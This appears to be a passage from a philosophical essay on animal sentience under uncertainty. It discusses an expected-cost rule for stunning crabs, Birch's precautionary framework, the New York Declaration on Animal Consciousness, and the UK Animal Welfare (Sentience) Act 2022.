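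John Searle, by contrast, thinks of beliefs as conscious states caused by certain brain processes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If he is right, any animal with beliefs is conscious. But we could not then use an animal's beliefs to discover that it is conscious, because its behaviour would show that it had beliefs only if we already had grounds for thinking it conscious. Searle points out that toy robot dogs also behave in some of the ways people do.

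Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to choose whichever corridor had the same colour as the entrance. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor that smelled like the entrance. Other bees, trained to choose the different colour, chose the different smell. If bees have beliefs at all, a reliabilist can say that these bees knew which corridor to take, without having any view about whether they consciously tasted the sugar at the end.

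## What to do when the evidence falls short of knowledge

A cook is holding a live crab over a pan of boiling water. The evidence that crabs feel pain does not yet meet the standard that a scientific claim should meet, and she can't wait for better evidence before cooking. Her decision raises three questions. Does anyone know that crabs are sentient? How probable is it that they are? Is that probability high enough to justify stunning the crab first?

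Someone can deny that anybody knows a crab is aware, put the probability at 0.25, and still think the cook should stun it. The vet who gave a cat a painkiller on a credence of 0.6 reasoned this way. People often confuse the questions of what we know, how probable awareness is, and what we should do. Griffin's critics supposedly concluded from the lack of proof that the probability of awareness, his *pA*, was 0. Others conclude that an unproven case means an animal needs no protection, which doesn't follow either.

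### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that protecting an animal costs C whether or not it is sentient, and averts harm H if it is. If the probability that it is sentient is *p*, leaving it unprotected has an expected cost of *p* × H. Protection is worth its cost when

*p* × H > C, which means *p* > C / H

If stunning a crab costs 1 unit and boiling it alive does 20 units of harm to a sentient crab, stunning is worthwhile above a threshold probability of sentience of 1/20, or 0.05. At a probability of 0.25, the expected harm of boiling it alive is 5 units, five times the cost of stunning. At 0.04, the expected harm is 0.8 units, less than the cost, so stunning isn't worthwhile.

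The threshold is low because failing to protect a sentient animal is much worse than protecting one that isn't sentient. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, make this argument about decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. If decapods are sentient, leaving them unprotected by law lets live boiling and claw removal go on causing immense suffering, whereas protecting them if they aren't sentient means needless regulation for some businesses. Browning and Birch cite an estimate that farms raise at least 250 billion decapods a year.

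Applying the rule requires answers to several hard questions. If C is the price of an electrical stunner and H is a crab's pain, someone has to put the two on one scale. The threshold rises to 0.5 if H is 2 instead of 20, and falls to 0.005 if H is 200. Two people could agree about every experiment on crabs and still disagree about stunning because one thinks a crab's pain would be faint.

The rule also needs a credible probability. If one biologist gives 0.01 and another 0.4, the threshold of 0.05 leads them to opposite conclusions. Averaging their figures gives 0.205, but assumes that both deserve equal weight. Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he gives no current theory of consciousness more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct, and that successors might soon replace them all. A precise figure derived from those theories wouldn't deserve much trust.

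The case for protecting an animal also depends on whether the protection would work. Browning and Birch point out that lawmakers can write detailed rules for slaughtering mammals because a lot of evidence shows which methods are more humane, and that no comparable evidence exists for insects. If a measure has only a 50% chance of sparing a sentient animal, the threshold for adopting it doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

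There is usually more than one way to protect an animal. Suppose stunning crabs imposes a burden of 1 and averts 15 of the 20 units of harm, while giving up crab imposes a burden of 8 and averts all 20. Compared with doing nothing, giving up crab is worthwhile if the probability that crabs feel pain is above 0.4. Compared with stunning, it adds 7 to the burden and averts only 5 more units of harm, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if we were certain that they do.

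Finally, if the possible harm H is large enough, almost any probability of suffering will rule out an action. Washing up with soap kills a great many bacteria. If their deaths would amount to a billion units of harm, and going without soap would do 100 units of harm, a one-in-a-million chance that bacteria suffer is enough to rule out soap. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, which suggests that we shouldn't multiply harm by a probability that no evidence supports.

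### Birch's precautionary framework

In the *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), a summary of his 2024 book, Birch proposes that policymakers ask whether an animal is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither", instead of whether it is sentient. An animal is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for them to identify what might harm the animal and to design and assess precautions. An investigation priority doesn't meet this standard yet but deserves further research. Policymakers can classify an animal this way without putting a number on the probability that it is sentient.

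Birch's framework starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering. If an animal is a sentience candidate, he thinks it is reckless or negligent to put it at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. He wants informed and inclusive democratic bodies to decide which ones are, and favours citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts, then deliberate. They would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. Stunning the cook's crab might pass all four tests. A ban on eating crab might fail the third if stunning prevents most of the suffering.

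Birch thinks serious disagreement about whether an animal is conscious is itself a reason to consider precautions. If we required proof first, crabs would go unprotected for as long as scientists disagreed. Birch thinks it is reasonable to believe that consciousness requires the prefrontal cortex, but unreasonable to be so sure that one ignores the possibility that older parts of the brain are enough.

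The framework needs agreement only on which possibilities are realistic, whereas the expected-cost rule also needs agreement on how probable each one is. The framework also handles bacteria better. Birch imagines someone who says that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays. We can call this person unreasonable without a theory that rules out feeling in bacteria, because he has no evidence that the day makes a difference. No one has evidence about what would spare bacteria pain either, so bacteria fail the second condition for being sentience candidates.

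Researchers disagree about how much evidence of sentience should be required before considering precautions to protect animals. In 2017 Birch required at least one credible indicator of sentience from an agreed list, and some critics wanted two, obtained independently. Bradshaw had suggested in 1998 that we should assume all animals are sentient, with or without evidence. Browning and Birch think this is less extreme than it sounds if it applies only to policy. Policymakers would ask what could hurt the animals if they were sentient and what could feasibly be done about it, and would use the evidence to design precautions instead of to decide whether to consider any.

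Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues observe in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that nearly everyone agrees we shouldn't take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but that it is hard to say which risks are excessive. Birch's framework leaves much of this to the judgment of the people who apply it, since deciding what is "realistic", "irresponsible" or "proportionate" involves weighing probabilities against values. In a commentary on Birch's book, Tomasz Żuradzki asks him to distinguish between kinds of risk aversion, which can lead to different policies, and to justify separately for each domain why overlooking sentience is worse than seeing it where there is none. This seems fair, since wrongly crediting a crab with feelings costs a restaurant the price of a stunner, while making the same mistake about a foetus could restrict what a pregnant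 woman may do.

### Two declarations

Scientists have twice issued joint statements about animal consciousness. Low (2012), in *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness*, wrote that "humans are not unique in possessing the neurological substrates that generate consciousness". He credited all mammals and birds with these substrates, along with "many other creatures, including octopuses". This is a claim about brains. It implies that the animals are conscious only if the substrates generate consciousness in them as they do in us, and researchers disagreed then, as they do now, about which parts of the brain are needed. Birch treats the declaration as a sign that the debate had moved on from whether any animals are conscious to which ones are, in Birch, Broom and colleagues (2022), *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?*

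The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* of April 2024 grades its claims by the strength of the evidence. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, its signatories find "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Where such a possibility exists, they add, "it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting that animal", as Scientific American reported. This last claim is ethical, and no experiment could establish it.

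Kristin Andrews explains on her page about the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that she and her fellow organisers chose a declaration over a review paper to show broad agreement on a "fairly conservative position". The number of signatories has grown from about 280 to nearly 600. But the signatures don't show what proportion of researchers agree, and one signatory could take "a realistic possibility" to mean 2 per cent while another takes it to mean 40.

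The declaration is also about conscious experience in general, which an insect might have without being able to feel pain. So someone who wants to protect insects from suffering needs the stronger claim that there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient.

### The 2022 Act

British law protected octopuses and crabs as sentient beings, in a limited sense, before anyone had settled whether they are sentient. Defra, the government department responsible for animal welfare, gives the history in its *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). EU law had required member states to pay "full regard" to animals' welfare in certain policies because animals are sentient, and the Conservative Party promised a British law on sentience in its 2019 manifesto. The bill at first covered only vertebrates. In 2020 Defra had commissioned the review in which Birch's team used eight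 criteria, and it published the review on 19 November 2021. The UK Parliament's amendment paper (2021) of the same date contains Lord Benyon's proposal to add "any cephalopod mollusc" and "any decapod crustacean". The House of Lords accepted the proposal, and the bill became law on 28 April 2022.

Evidence for some of these animals, such as shrimps, was thin largely because scientists had barely studied them. Birch's team had therefore advised against protecting only octopuses and true crabs. This was a precautionary choice that neither a demand for proof nor a species-by-species calculation would have produced.

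The Act set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must reply to Parliament within three months. The Act doesn't prohibit any treatment of crabs, and animals' welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. In an announcement reproduced by the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation (2021), the government promised "no direct impact on shellfish catching or in restaurant kitchens". Ministers can extend the Act to other invertebrates by regulations that both Houses approve, but as of November 2026 they had not done so.

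Other laws still cover different animals. Two members of the Animal Sentience Committee set out the inconsistencies in its letter of January 2026, *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs, so a researcher in Britain needs no licence to give a hermit crab electric shocks. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which prohibits cruelty, covers neither. The committee recommended using the 2022 definition throughout and setting up a clear process for reviewing new evidence.

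Live boiling may be the first practice to end. In December 2025 the UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promised guidance "clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". The trade magazine The Staff Canteen later told chefs that this involved no change in the law. The Animal Law Foundation, a campaigning group, thinks none is needed. In a letter to the Welsh Government, summarised in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (July 2026), it points out that existing regulations already forbid causing invertebrates "avoidable" pain when killing them. A competent person can split a lobster in ten seconds, whereas boiling can take several minutes, so the pain of boiling is avoidable. The argument relies on the 2022 Act for its assumption that lobsters feel pain. A court might not accept that step, because the Act defines "animal" only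 for its own purposes.

Reform has been slow. In November 2026 the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), a separate advisory body, listed its review of decapod welfare among projects to undertake later. On 26 November, 126 academics and professionals asked ministers in an open letter to make the laws consistent and to decide how evidence about new groups, such as farmed insects, should trigger a formal review. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reproduces the letter. The signatories cite the New York Declaration as recognising a realistic possibility of "sentience" in insects, although the Declaration refers to conscious experience.

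### Do high stakes make it harder to know?

Some philosophers think the stakes affect what we know as well as what we should do. Jason Stanley defended this view in his 2005 book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, using an example adapted from Keith DeRose. Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday, sees long queues and decides to come back the next day. She remembers it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, she seems to know the bank will be open on Saturday. But suppose she has a large bill to pay, her account is nearly empty, and her wife reminds her that banks sometimes change their hours. Now she seems not to know, although her memory is no worse. Stanley concluded that a person needs better evidence to know something when more depends on it.

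Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath connect knowledge with action more directly. They hold, roughly, that if you know something, you may act on it. Suppose the cook's credence that crabs feel nothing is 0.97. With C at 1 and H at 20, she may boil the crab without stunning it, because the probability that it is sentient, 0.03, is below the threshold of 0.05. So she could know that crabs feel nothing, if that is true. If H were 200, she would need a credence above 0.995, so on this view she would no longer know it, although she would have learned nothing new about crabs.

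On Fantl and McGrath's principle, whether high stakes make it harder to claim knowledge about animals depends on the claim. If the belief that crabs *are* sentient is false, acting on it wastes the price of a stunner, so the harm crabs might suffer without protection gives us no reason to deny that someone knows they are sentient. A high cost of protection might, if acting on the belief meant closing a fishery on which a town depends. High stakes are often said to make knowledge harder to claim and protection easier to justify. If they raise the standard for every claim about crabs' feelings, they do both, but without contradiction. A biologist can say that too much is at stake for her to claim to know that crabs feel pain, and that for the same reason cooks should stun them.

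Process reliabilists have little reason to accept that stakes affect knowledge, because the cook's way of forming beliefs about crabs is right just as often when more depends on it. They can say that Hannah should check the bank's hours because a mistake would be expensive, whether or not she knows them. Goldman left the required degree of reliability vague, so a reliabilist could let it rise with the stakes, but the main reason to do so would be our intuitions about cases like Hannah's. In 2019 David Rose and a large international team reported that raising the stakes had no real effect on whether people said that someone knew.

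Stakes clearly matter to what experts should announce. Philosophers of science call the danger of drawing a wrong conclusion from uncertain evidence "inductive risk". Birch's example is a task force that declared in 1994 that patients in a vegetative state could not feel pain. Doctors thought Kate Bainbridge was in this state and gave her no pain relief. She later recovered and wrote that she had needed it. In other cases, Adrian Owen's group asked patients in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around their house for "no", and some gave clear answers. Specialists who reviewed diagnoses of such conditions estimated that about 40 per cent were wrong. The task force could have said that the evidence was uncertain and recommended painkillers anyway.

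### Caution in ethics and standards in science

LeDoux agrees that we should err on the side of caution in ethical decisions, but says this is no reason to loosen the scientific criteria for animal consciousness. Browning and Birch likewise call it a confusion to think that precaution can settle which animals are sentient. They are right, because H affects the threshold for protecting an animal but not the likelihood ratio of any marker. For example, a crab guarding its claw is equally strong evidence of pain however many people eat crabs.

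Policy can affect how people describe the evidence. Birch's team found "strong" evidence of sentience in true crabs but only "substantial" evidence in hermit crabs and their relatives. Yet in its letter, the Animal Sentience Committee says their review found strong evidence for decapods and cephalopods as a whole. A precautionary decision to protect the whole group has begun to look like a finding about all its members. A critic in The Transmitter has a similar worry, calling the New York Declaration a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research.

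Andrews wants scientists to go further than precaution requires. In a 2024 article, "All Animals Are Conscious", she proposed that they assume every animal is conscious and investigate how, instead of whether. She thinks that markers can't settle which animals are conscious until we have a secure theory of consciousness, and that we are unlikely to get one by studying mainly people and their close relatives. If researchers assumed that the nematode worm is conscious, they could look for the basis of its consciousness in a nervous system far simpler than ours. Her proposal is about how to do research, unlike Bradshaw's, which was about how to treat animals.

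Scientists can assume that all animals are conscious without believing it, and the assumption might lead to experiments that nobody would otherwise attempt. But it can't be evidence for itself. If a worm fails every test, a researcher who assumes that it is conscious can always conclude that its consciousness is of an unfamiliar kind. She also can't estimate how often a marker of consciousness appears in animals that feel nothing, because she has assumed that there aren't any. If she believes that worms are conscious merely because her research programme assumes it, then by reliabilist standards she doesn't know it, even if it is true.

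Browning makes a more modest suggestion in *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* She too would investigate which feelings an animal has, such as hunger or mild pressure, and how strong they are, without first asking whether it has any. But she expects that many animals may have no feelings to find.
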